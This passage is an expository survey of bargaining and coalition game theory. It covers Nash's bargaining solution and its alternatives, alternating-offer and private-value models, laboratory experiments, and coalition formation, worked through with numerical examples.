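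5. Go back to the original units. By the rescaling condition, the rule still picks the same agreement.

Conversely, maximising the product of the players' gains meets all four conditions. For example, doubling one player's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking of agreements stays the same. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains would fail this condition, because the doubling could change the ranking.

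In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract, the disagreement point is (1, 1). Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, for a product of 4. A contract to toss a coin between mutual cooperation and defection by the row player alone gives the row player a gain of 3 and the column player a gain of 0.5, for a product of 1.5. Nash's solution is mutual cooperation.

### Bill and Jack

In Nash's own example, two people can swap goods but have no money. Kuhn takes the goods Nash chose as evidence that a teenager wrote the paper, and says neither colleagues nor the journal's editor could persuade Nash to change them.

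| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The value of a bundle of goods to each bargainer is the sum of the values of its items. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, a gain of 5. Small changes to the trade lower the product of the two gains.

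| Trade | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Bill also gives the box | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Jack keeps the knife | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Jack also gives the hat | 14 | 3 | 42 |

Lotteries between trades do no better. The units of utility are arbitrary, so Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 do not mean that Bill gets the better deal. Multiplying Jack's utilities by 2.4 would make both gains 12.

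The problem is simpler if Bill and Jack can pay each other and each player's utility rises in proportion to his money. If the numbers in the table are dollars, they should make the trade with the largest total gain, in which Bill keeps the ball, and split the $18 gain equally. Bill gains $14 from the exchange of goods, so he pays Jack $5 and each ends up $9 ahead.

### Why caution costs a bargainer money

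Two players can divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If both are risk-neutral, so that their utility is just the money, symmetry gives each $50. Now suppose one is risk-neutral and the other's utility is the square root of the money she gets. If he gets *x*, the product of gains is *x*√(100 − *x*). This is largest when 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so he gets about $67 and she about $33.

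Suppose each player considers holding out for one more dollar at some risk that the talks collapse. At an even split, he would accept a risk of up to 2%, but she would accept only about 1%, because she values the extra dollar less relative to what she already has. When he gets $67 and she gets $33, both would accept about 1.5%. The solution therefore favours the player who is more willing to risk a breakdown, which is not what most people mean by a fair division. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, remarks that Nash was not clear whether he was predicting what bargainers do or recommending what they should do.

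This result is about dividing a sure sum. When the agreements themselves involve risk, the more cautious player can sometimes do better.

### Do unavailable agreements matter?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four conditions. Nash argues that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others. Crawford finds the condition natural for one person's choices but less compelling for bargaining. A compromise may depend on what each side could have hoped for, which can change when options are removed.

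Suppose two risk-neutral players divide $100, but a rule prevents the second from getting more than $50. Nash's solution is still an even split, since that is what they would choose without the rule. The second player then gets her maximum possible amount, while the first gets half of his.

New agreements can also make a player worse off. Suppose the efficient agreements lie along straight lines from (0, 100) to (80, 80) and from there to (100, 0). Nash's solution is (80, 80). Now the players discover an agreement that gives them (100, 76), and they can again use lotteries. Whatever the first player gets, the second player's best possible payoff is at least as high as before. But the solution moves to (100, 76), because the product of the payoffs there is 7,600 rather than 6,400, and the second player's payoff falls from 80 to 76.

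Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the disputed condition. Their condition requires that if new agreements become possible but one player's highest possible payoff stays the same, the other player does not end up worse off. Here, a player's highest possible payoff is the most he could get if the other did no better than at disagreement. Together with rescaling, efficiency and symmetry, this condition also leaves exactly one rule, which gives both players the same fraction of their highest possible gains and makes that fraction as large as possible.

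In the example with the new agreement, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (80, 80) to about (80.6, 80.6), so both players gain. When $100 is divided, the solution gives the risk-neutral player about $62 and the cautious one about $38. For Bill and Jack, whose highest possible gains are 18 and 8.5, the solution is a lottery in which they make Nash's trade, but Jack has about a 14% chance of keeping the knife. Each has an expected gain of 62% of his highest possible gain.

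The objection to this rule is that it relies on extreme agreements that nobody expects to sign. Some experimental evidence also supports Nash's condition. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen had ten pairs of students divide a dollar, with one student in each pair limited to 60 cents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give that student 37.5 cents, but all ten pairs split the dollar evenly, as did ten other pairs without the limit. Similar limits had no significant effect in Roth and Malouf's own experiment either. However, people may have chosen an even split because it is the obvious one, in which case these results are weak evidence about less symmetrical problems.

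### Replacing the efficiency assumption

Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that, if the other three conditions hold, the efficiency condition can be replaced by the seemingly weaker requirement that both players always gain something from the agreement.

He argues by contradiction. Suppose a rule gives each of two risk-neutral players $40 when there is $100 to divide, so $20 is wasted. If there is only $80 to divide, $40 each is still feasible, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still pick it. But the smaller problem is the original one with every payoff multiplied by 0.8, so by the rescaling condition each player must get 0.8 × $40, or $32, which contradicts the first result. A similar contradiction arises for any wasteful agreement, because one can always scale the payoffs down until an agreement that dominated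 the wasteful one gives exactly the payoffs the wasteful one originally gave.

Roth adds that it would even be enough to require that no player loses by the agreement, as long as the rule does not always pick disagreement. A rule that meets this requirement and the other three conditions must therefore either always pick an efficient agreement or always pick disagreement. This makes the efficiency condition easier to accept, but the theorem is about rules that cover every possible bargaining problem. It does not guarantee that two people negotiating once will reach an agreement.

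### Threats and the disagreement point

The solution depends on the disagreement point. When two risk-neutral players divide $100, each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. If the first player would get $20 from another source without an agreement and the second would get nothing, the players have $80 left to share, so the first gets $60 and the second gets $40.

A player can achieve the same effect by threatening harm. Suppose the first player can commit to an action that would cost her $5 and the second player $25 if the talks fail. An agreement is now worth $130 more to the two of them than failed talks, so each gains $65 relative to failure. After subtracting the $5 she would have lost, the first player gets $60 instead of $50, without carrying out the threat.

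*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) models bargaining in which the players first choose their threats. In Chicken, for example, if both drivers threaten to dare, the disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst outcome in the game, and by symmetry they agree that both will yield, for 6 each. If one threatens to dare and the other to yield, the disagreement point is (7, 2), which is already efficient, so the second driver cannot bargain for more. Threatening to dare is better against either threat, so both drivers make that threat and then agree to yield.

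When two players divide a fixed sum of money, the first player's share depends only on the difference between their disagreement payoffs. Their interests are therefore exactly opposed when they choose threats, though not in the bargaining that follows. If nothing binds the players to their threats, the analyst should base the disagreement payoffs on what they would actually do if they failed to agree.

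### Deriving the agreement from a negotiation

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not the steps that lead to it. His other approach, modelling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, is known as the Nash programme. Harsanyi told the 1994 seminar that game theorists at first largely ignored the idea, keeping cooperative and non-cooperative theory apart, and took it up in earnest only in the 1970s.

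Nash's own model is the demand game, in which both players name their demands at the same time. With $100 to divide, every pair of demands that adds up to $100 is an efficient equilibrium, because a player who asked for less would get less, and one who asked for more would get nothing. But both players demanding the full $100 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by lowering his demand alone.

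To select among the equilibria, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A player who raises his demand gets more if the deal goes through but makes it less likely to. At his best demand, these effects balance:

*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*) = *h*

Here *u*(*x*) is his utility from his demand *x*, *u*′(*x*) is the extra utility from one more dollar, and *h* is the chance that demanding one more dollar causes an otherwise successful deal to fail. That chance depends only on the total of the two demands, so it is the same for both players. The ratio *u*′/*u* must therefore be the same for both, which is the condition for maximizing the product of their gains. The ratio is 1/*x* for the risk-neutral player and 1/(2*y*) for the player with square-root utility, where *y* is her demand, so he demands twice as much as she does. As the uncertainty disappears, their demands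 approach 67 and 33 dollars.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a negotiation in which two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal. After each refusal, a period passes and the player who refused makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay reduces the value of an agreement because each player weights a payoff one period later by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1.

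This game also has many Nash equilibria. The second player might plan to refuse anything below 90%, in which case the first player does best to offer her 90%. But her plan is not credible. If she expects 90% tomorrow and *d* is 0.9, she would be better off accepting 85% today, since tomorrow's share is worth only 81% to her now. Rubinstein therefore required a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach.

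Let *M* be the largest share a proposer could get in any such equilibrium and *m* the smallest. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer, which is worth at least *dm* to her now, so the current proposer can get at most 1 − *dm*. She will accept anything above *dM*, so he can get at least 1 − *dM*. The gap between *M* and *m* is therefore at most *d* times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. A proposer's share *x* must then satisfy *x* = 1 − *dx*, so

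*x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

The other player gets *d*/(1 + *d*) and accepts at once. The first proposer gets two thirds if *d* is 0.5 and about 53% if *d* is 0.9. The advantage of going first disappears as *d* approaches 1. If the players have different discount factors *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first proposer gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). This is 67% when *d*₁ is 0.99 and *d*₂ is 0.98, so small differences in patience have a large effect on the split.

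In this model, efficiency follows from the proposer's incentives. As Crawford explains, the proposer gets whatever is left after the other player's share, so he wants to make the total as large as possible.

The model's outcome also approaches Nash's solution as *d* approaches 1. When the risk-neutral player and the cautious one divide $100 and *d* is 0.9 for both, they settle on 70 and 30 if he proposes first and 63 and 37 if she does. The two divisions have the same product of utilities, and Nash's division lies between them. If *d* is 0.99, the divisions move closer together, to 67.0 and 33.0 or 66.3 and 33.7. Serrano's survey describes the general result, which is due to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky.

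These two very different models give the same answer, which is good evidence that the answer does not depend on one special procedure. It does depend on some features of the procedure, however. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each period of delay. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other player's, he gets everything. If it is higher, he gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* studies bargainers who also play a game with each other in each period without an agreement, as a firm and a union might during a dispute. If the bargainers are patient enough, there can be equilibria with long and wasteful delays, even though both players are rational and fully informed.

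Other procedures lead to other solutions. In Moulin's procedure, each player bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other player refuses it, the refuser makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise the talks fail. The only subgame-perfect outcome is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The extreme agreements matter in this procedure because a refusal can lead to one.

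Serrano warns against treating such results as the foundation of a solution. A procedure can produce any solution by carrying it out if both players agree to it and punishing them if they don't. A derivation is informative only if people might plausibly negotiate using its procedure.

### Bargaining when values are private

All these models assume that each player knows what an agreement is worth to the other. But a seller usually does not know how much a buyer would pay. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this uncertainty can make efficiency impossible.

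Suppose the seller's value for an object and the buyer's are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each player knows only their own value. An efficient procedure would transfer the object whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with a value of *v* would then trade with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower.

A buyer can always behave as if his value were slightly lower than it is. He then trades as often and pays as much as a buyer with that lower value, but gets an object he values more. So his expected gain must exceed that buyer's by at least the difference in value times that buyer's chance of trading. Adding up these differences from 0 to *v* gives at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain 1/6 on average. But efficient trade creates an average total gain of only 1/6, so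 the players would need an outside subsidy of another 1/6.

The argument covers every procedure that both players would willingly join, because a player can imitate another type in any of them. The general theorem holds whenever the ranges of the two values overlap and every value within each range is possible.

The best procedure for this example trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game that produces this result. Each player names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, and a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, she asks for about 0.58 and he offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though both would have benefited.

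This happens in 44% of the cases where a trade would be worthwhile, but those are the cases with the least to gain. The average gain from trade is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. The best procedure therefore realises 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

The result has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this stops working once every value in between has even a small chance of occurring. They assume that a player's value for the object does not depend on how much money he has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) instead assumes that people want the object more when they are richer. Efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect the players' utilities too strongly.

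### What people agree on in the laboratory

In Roth and Malouf's experiment, students at separate computer terminals had 12 minutes to divide chips that they could exchange for money. They could send each other messages and offers but did not know who their partner was. Of 184 games, 7 (4%) ended without an agreement, and 164 of the 177 agreements were efficient.

The results of this experiment largely supported the efficiency condition, but not the rescaling condition. In some pairs, a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. Under the rescaling condition, tripling one player's payoffs should not change the agreement, so Nash's solution gives each player 50 of the 100 chips. Dividing the money equally would give 75 chips to the player with 1-cent chips and 25 to the other. When each player knew only the value of their own chips, they split the chips evenly. When both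 knew both values, the average split was about 68 and 32.

An earlier experiment by Roth and Malouf, published in 1979, addressed the objection that money is not utility by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a personal prize. Anyone who prefers a better chance of winning has a utility proportional to the number of tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. The prizes were $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. When both knew this, the player with the smaller prize got on average about 35 more tickets than the other. When each knew only their own prize, the division was close to even.

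So people do compare their winnings with the other player's, which Nash's theory does not allow for. They may simply care about fairness, in which case their payoff includes more than the tickets. But the players in these experiments also used fairness strategically. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied who knew about the prizes. In Crawford's account, players with a $20 prize usually hid it from partners with a $5 prize who did not already know about it. Many of those partners suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for an even split of the tickets. Crawford concludes that the players used ideas about equality mainly to coordinate on one of many possible agreements.

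Across three experiments by Roth and his colleagues, 8% to 33% of games ended in disagreement, even though the players knew all the possible divisions of the tickets. Disagreement was most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of equality, or when they were unsure what their partner knew.

Roth suggested that such players are in a mixed equilibrium of the demand game. With prizes of $5 and $20, an equal division of expected money gives the players 80 and 20 tickets, while an equal division of tickets gives them 50 each. Suppose each player either insists on the standard that favours them or accepts the other standard. The player with the $5 prize is indifferent between demanding 80 and 50 if the other player concedes five eighths of the time. The player with the $20 prize is indifferent between demanding 50 and 20 if the other player concedes two fifths of the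 time. At these rates, the talks fail in 22.5% of games because both players insist. The failure rates Roth calculated this way were close to those in the experiments, but a later and more comprehensive experiment did not support the model.

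## Bargaining among three or more players who can form coalitions

When two people bargain, the only alternative to a deal is no deal, but when three people bargain, any two of them can also make their own deal and leave the third with nothing. What a player can demand then depends on who else would accept her as a partner, which a single disagreement point cannot represent.

Game theorists use a characteristic function to describe bargaining among three or more players who can form coalitions. The function assigns each coalition a worth, which is the total its members can secure by acting together. The simplest version assumes transferable utility, which means the worth is a single number that the members can divide however they like. This requires a common unit, so the worths below are in dollars, and each player's utility equals the money they receive.

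Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are thinking of starting a business. Any one of them alone would earn nothing, any two would earn $70, and all three would earn $120. It is efficient for all three to join, but they still have to agree on how to divide the $120.

A division of the grand coalition's worth is in the core if no coalition could earn more for its members by acting alone. An equal split of the $120 is in the core because it gives each player $40 and any pair $80, more than the $70 the pair could earn without the third player. A pair gets at least $70 whenever the third player gets at most $50, so the core contains every division of the $120 in which nobody gets more than $50.

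Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, shows that the core stays the same if we count only credible threats to leave, meaning threats by groups that would not themselves split up after leaving. If some members of a departing group could do better still by breaking away from the rest, they would also be better off than under the original proposal, so they could have objected to it directly.

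### When no division is safe

Now suppose each pair could earn $90. Joining together is still efficient, because the third person adds $30 to what any pair can earn. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three shares. A division in the core would have to satisfy

*a* + *b* ≥ 90, *a* + *c* ≥ 90 and *b* + *c* ≥ 90.

Each share appears twice, so adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 270. The shares would have to add up to at least $135, but there is only $120 to divide, so the core is empty.

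This means that someone can always upset a proposed deal. If all three agree to take $40 each, Ann and Ben can leave and take $45 each. Cara, who now has nothing, can offer Ann $50 and keep $40. Ben can then offer Cara $45 and keep $45, which leaves Ann out.

A pair can do better than the equal split if it is worth more than $80, two thirds of $120. More generally, if a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the core is non-empty exactly when the grand coalition is worth at least as much per head as every smaller coalition. Ray applies this test to majority voting. If a bare majority of an odd number of voters can take all of a fixed sum, it has more per head than the full group, so every division is open to challenge.

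Olga Bondareva in 1962 and Shapley in 1967 published a general test for games that treat players differently. Each coalition except the grand coalition is given a weight between 0 and 1, so that for each player, the weights of the coalitions she belongs to add up to 1. By the Bondareva-Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if the weighted sum of these coalitions' worths never exceeds the worth of the grand coalition, whichever such weights are chosen.

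Each weight can represent a share of a working day. If Ann spends half the day working with Ben and half with Cara, and Ben and Cara also spend half a day together, each pair has a weight of one half. If a pair earns $90 in a full day, the three half-days bring in $135, more than the $120 all three would earn by working together all day. If a pair earns $70, the half-days bring in $105, which is less than $120.

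One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. In a core division, the members of each coalition together get at least its worth. If we multiply each of these inequalities by the coalition's weight and add them up, each player's share is counted exactly once, so the sum of the weighted worths cannot exceed the total being divided. The other direction is harder, and Ray (2006) proves it in *Binding Agreements II* with a theorem about separating two sets by a plane.

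Infinitely many weights are possible, but an analyst has to check only a finite number. With three players, if separate coalitions never lose by merging, one check is enough: the core is non-empty exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the worth of the grand coalition.

### Paying players for what they add

The core can be empty or contain a wide range of divisions, whereas the Shapley value is always a single division. If the players join a group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which she raises the group's worth, a player's Shapley value is the average of what she receives over all possible joining orders.

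Suppose Ann and Ben could earn $90 together, Ann and Cara $60, and Ben and Cara $30, while all three could still earn $120.

| Order of joining | Ann adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **55** | **40** | **25** |

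This division is in the core. Ann and Ben get $95 together and could earn $90 alone. Ann and Cara get $80 and could earn $60, and Ben and Cara get $65 and could earn $30.

Shapley argued for the value on grounds of fairness. It is the only rule that always pays out the full total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives the same result whether players divide the gains from two projects separately or together. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* applies the value to the discounts that a group can earn by coordinating its cooling loads.

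A fair division in this sense may still be unstable. When every pair is worth $90, each player's Shapley value is $40, and any pair would do better by leaving. The Shapley values can also lie outside the core when the core is not empty. Suppose Ann has a right-hand glove, Ben and Cara each have a left-hand glove, and a matching pair sells for $120. In the core, Ann gets all $120, because if Ben got anything, Ann and Cara could trade without him and share his part. The Shapley values are $80 for Ann and $20 each for Ben and Cara. Ray points out that with one surplus left-hand glove, the holders of left-hand gloves get nothing in the core, even if there are thousands of gloves on each side.

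Nash's two-player solution also has a counterpart for coalitions, the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. With pairs worth $90, $60 and $30, it gives Ann and Ben $45 each and Cara $30, which is the most she can have before the other two would do better on their own. Compte and Jehiel found in 2010, according to Serrano, that patient players in a model of coalition bargaining approach this division whenever their bargaining has an efficient stationary equilibrium. In a stationary equilibrium, strategies do not depend on past offers. The condition may not hold, because bargaining in coalitions is not always efficient.

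### Whether binding agreements always lead to efficiency

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome, however the law assigns rights between them. Their relative power would affect only who gets what. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) describes a consensus among economists that bargaining is efficient whenever people can write binding agreements and nobody has private information. The reasoning is that any inefficient agreement can be replaced by one that everyone prefers.

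The game with pairs worth $90 is a good test of this, because all three players have complete information and can sign any agreement. Suppose that in each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division. If everyone in the proposed coalition accepts, it forms, bargaining ends, and anyone outside it gets nothing. If anyone refuses, a period passes and another round begins. The players share a discount factor *d* above 3/4. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, traces this procedure to work by Binmore on two players, Baron and Ferejohn on majority votes, and Okada on coalitions in general.

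In a subgame-perfect equilibrium that treats the players alike and in which nobody's behaviour depends on past offers, each player expects the same amount, *w*, before chance picks a proposer. A player who refuses an offer can expect *w* one period later, which is worth *dw* now, so a proposer has to offer each partner *dw*.

1. A proposer who invites one partner keeps 90 − *dw*, and one who invites both keeps 120 − 2*dw*. The second partner adds $30 and costs *dw*.
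2. If proposers always invited both, the players would share $120 at once and *w* would be 40. But then *dw* would be more than 30, because *d* is above 3/4, and a proposer would gain by leaving someone out.
3. If proposers always invited one, the players would share $90 and *w* would be 30. But then *dw* would be less than 30, and a proposer would gain by inviting both.
4. Proposers must therefore sometimes invite one partner and sometimes both, which requires *dw* = 30, or *w* = 30/*d*.
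5. Let *p* be the probability that all three join. The total they expect is 90 + 30*p*, and it must equal 3*w*, which is 90/*d*. So

*p* = 3(1/*d* − 1).

| Discount factor | Chance that all three join | Average total earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% | $112.50 |
| 0.90 | 33% | $100.00 |
| 0.95 | 16% | $94.74 |
| 0.99 | 3% | $90.91 |

As *d* approaches 1, the chance that all three join approaches zero, and the players waste almost a quarter of what they could have earned. More patience makes the result worse because a player who loses little by waiting must be paid more to join. In every case the proposer keeps $60 and pays each partner $30.

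Ray attributes the waste to the difference between what a partner adds to the group's total and what she adds to the proposer's share. Including the third person creates another $30, but the proposer has to give it up because any player in the deal can refuse. If only Ann could make proposals, she would include both others, offer them next to nothing and keep about $120. That outcome would be efficient, though few people would call it fair.

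Other equilibria are possible in this example. Ray notes that with three or more players there is "a plethora" of subgame-perfect equilibria if behaviour can depend on past offers, and Montero finds that even players in identical positions may receive different payoffs. The example therefore shows only that Ann, Ben and Cara could waste money, but that is enough to refute the claim that full information and binding contracts always prevent waste.

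The bargaining procedure also affects how much the players waste. If the first player to refuse an offer makes the next one, as in Rubinstein's two-player model, a partner in a pair can demand nearly half of the $90. When *d* is 0.9, the proposer must pay each partner about $42.60, which is more than the $30 the third person adds, so two players always leave the third out. Montero finds that choosing proposers at random is at least as efficient as this rule if the players are interchangeable, only one coalition forms and it does not affect outsiders, but that neither procedure is more efficient in general.

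Ray proves that an empty core always leads to waste if the first player to refuse an offer proposes next and the players are sufficiently patient and behave in ways that do not depend on past offers. Waste can also occur when the core is non-empty. In a version of his example, an employer can produce $100 with one worker or $130 with two, and no other group can produce anything. The core includes the division that gives the employer $100 and each worker $15. But a worker who can refuse and make a counter-offer can get almost $50. A second worker would add $30 and cost almost $50, so the employer hires only one. The employer would hire both if the second added more than $50.

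Restricting contracts can therefore help. If Ann, Ben and Cara could sign only agreements that included all three, no proposer could exclude anyone, and they would share the $120 immediately.

### When a coalition's payoff depends on outsiders

So far, what a pair could earn did not depend on what the third person did, but in many real cases it does. A group of countries that cuts pollution benefits those outside the group, and a merger changes the market for the firms that stay out. A characteristic function cannot represent these effects because it gives each coalition a single worth.

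One traditional solution defines a coalition's worth as what it could secure if everyone else tried to hurt it. Cournot's two firms each earn 900 if they compete, and they could share 2,025 as a cartel. Either firm could flood the market and drive the other's profit to zero, so by this method each firm alone is worth nothing, and every division of the 2,025 is in the core. Ray and Vohra object that a firm has no reason to be so "bloodthirsty". A firm that breaks off the talks can expect 900, so it will not accept less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw the problem in 1944 and replied that threats of harm can extract compensation, but they admitted that the real justification for their method would have to come from its success in examples.

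Ray and Vohra instead ask what would happen after a group left. In their model, all the players start in one coalition, and any group may leave to form its own but cannot come back. The members of each coalition can bind each other to a joint plan, but the coalitions compete with each other as in a Nash equilibrium. Before leaving, a group has to predict whether it would stay together and whether the players left behind would.

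The earlier example, in which firms face a price of 10 minus total output and a cost of 2 per unit, shows how this can break up a profitable merger. Merged firms act as one, so profits depend only on the number of separate groups.

| Separate groups | Profit of each group | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 7.11 | 14.22 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 10.24 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 8.89 |

With three firms, the full merger is stable. If one firm left, the other two would also separate, because they would earn less as a merged pair than as two separate firms. The firm that left would then earn 4 instead of 5.33.

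With five firms, a full merger earns 3.2 per firm. If one firm left, the remaining four would share 7.11, or 1.78 each. Two of them would then do better to leave as a pair, since each of the three resulting groups would earn 4, giving each member of a pair 2. The break-up would stop there because if one pair separated, the other would too, and each of the five firms would earn only 1.78. The first firm to leave would therefore earn 4 instead of 3.2. The merged company cannot pay all five firms enough to stay, because that would take 20 and it earns only 16.

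The lone firm free-rides on the pairs, which restrict their output to keep the price up. It benefits from the higher price without restricting its own output as much. Together the five firms earn 12 instead of 16, which is inefficient for them, though their customers pay less.

Ray and Vohra worked out such industries with up to nine firms. With five to eight firms, the outcome must be inefficient, while in the other cases there is an efficient equilibrium. This pattern arises because a large group holds together if anyone's departure would set off a general collapse, but fails if some smaller arrangement would survive. They also prove that, with three or more players, there are games in which every binding agreement is inefficient. This remains true after small changes to the payoffs, and whether the players who leave are optimistic or pessimistic about what the others will do.

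### Free riders who could have signed

Public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, produce the same pattern. In Ray and Vohra's 1997 model of a public good, full cooperation survives only for certain numbers of players. Otherwise, some players form a group to provide the good, and the rest enjoy it without contributing. This happens even without the usual causes of free riding, since agreements to contribute can be enforced and nobody hides how much they value the good.

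Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, give an example with regions that control pollution. Each unit of control by a region is worth 1 to every region, including itself, and *z* units cost the region *z*²/2. A region acting alone does best to carry out 1 unit. In a coalition of *s* regions, each member carries out *s* units, because each unit benefits all *s* of them. Coalitions form one after another and cannot change once formed.

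With four regions, full cooperation produces 16 units of control. Every region gets a benefit of 16 at a cost of 8, for a payoff of 8. If one region stays out, the other three still do best to cooperate. They produce 9 units and the outsider produces 1, so the outsider gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 0.5, for a payoff of 9.5. The three who cooperate get 5.5 each. Whichever region moves first therefore commits itself to staying out, and the total payoff falls from 32 to 26. Paying every region 9.5 to join would take 38, which is more than the 32 that full cooperation yields.

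| Regions | Payoff to each if all cooperate | Payoff to a region that stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | All cooperate |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | All cooperate (if ties favour the larger group) |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | One stays out, three cooperate |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | All cooperate |

Adding a fifth region restores full cooperation. If one of the five stayed out, the other four would be in the position just described, and another of them would stay out too, leaving the first with only 10.5. The next numbers of regions at which all cooperate are eight and thirteen.

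The exact numbers depend on the cost formula, so counting countries is not a reliable way to predict whether a treaty will succeed. The broader findings are more useful. Identical regions may end up with very unequal payoffs, because if an inefficiency hurt them all equally, they would all have a reason to sign a treaty to remove it. For the same reason, cooperation never breaks down completely. In this model, the total payoff with *n* regions is always higher than *n*/2 regions could achieve by cooperating fully, and a hundred regions would form at most seven coalitions.

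### Whether renegotiation restores efficiency

Defenders of Coase can reply that the original argument doesn't require the first agreement to be final. If Ann and Ben sign for $90 and leave Cara out, there is still $30 to gain. They can replace their contract with one that includes Cara and gives each of the three $10 more.

The reply is largely right for games in which coalitions do not affect outsiders. Montero cites several models in which renegotiation costs nothing and the players eventually reach an efficient outcome. They may lose something before they reach it, but patient players lose little from a short delay.

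Montero also notes that real coalitions might not be open to change, because forming one can involve sunk costs, as when two firms combine their factories and lay off duplicate staff. In a model by Bloch and Gomes, players can renegotiate in principle, but a coalition can take irreversible steps that commit it to staying as it is, and the outcome may again be inefficient.

Efficiency is harder to achieve when coalitions affect outsiders. Montero lists some models with such effects in which costless renegotiation still leads to efficiency. But Ray and Vohra (2013) conclude in their survey, *Coalition Formation*, that renegotiation does not restore efficiency in general. In the pollution example, the three cooperating regions and the outsider could still share the 6 they are wasting. But because each region knows this, it has even more reason to stay outside and wait for an offer.

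In Ray and Vohra's framework, two players with full information and binding contracts always cooperate if both gain by it, but three or more may not. Ray and Vohra distinguish enforcing an agreement from forming one. A court can make the members of a cartel keep their agreement, but it does not make a firm join, so deciding whether to join is a non-cooperative game even if everything that follows is cooperative.

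### Coalitions in experiments

In 1954, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering ran one of the first economics experiments on coalition bargaining, telling people what each coalition was worth and letting them bargain. In Nash's later agencies method, cooperation starts with an election in which each player may vote to accept another as an agent, giving that agent something like a "power of attorney", in Nash's words. Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten studied this method in the laboratory in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012).

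More recent experiments suggest that people do not reliably find the coalitions the core predicts. Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, had people play an interactive simulation of two glove games. Coalitions consistent with the core formed in about 42% of 62 trial games. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many groupings were possible and how easily people could have formed a core-consistent one by chance.

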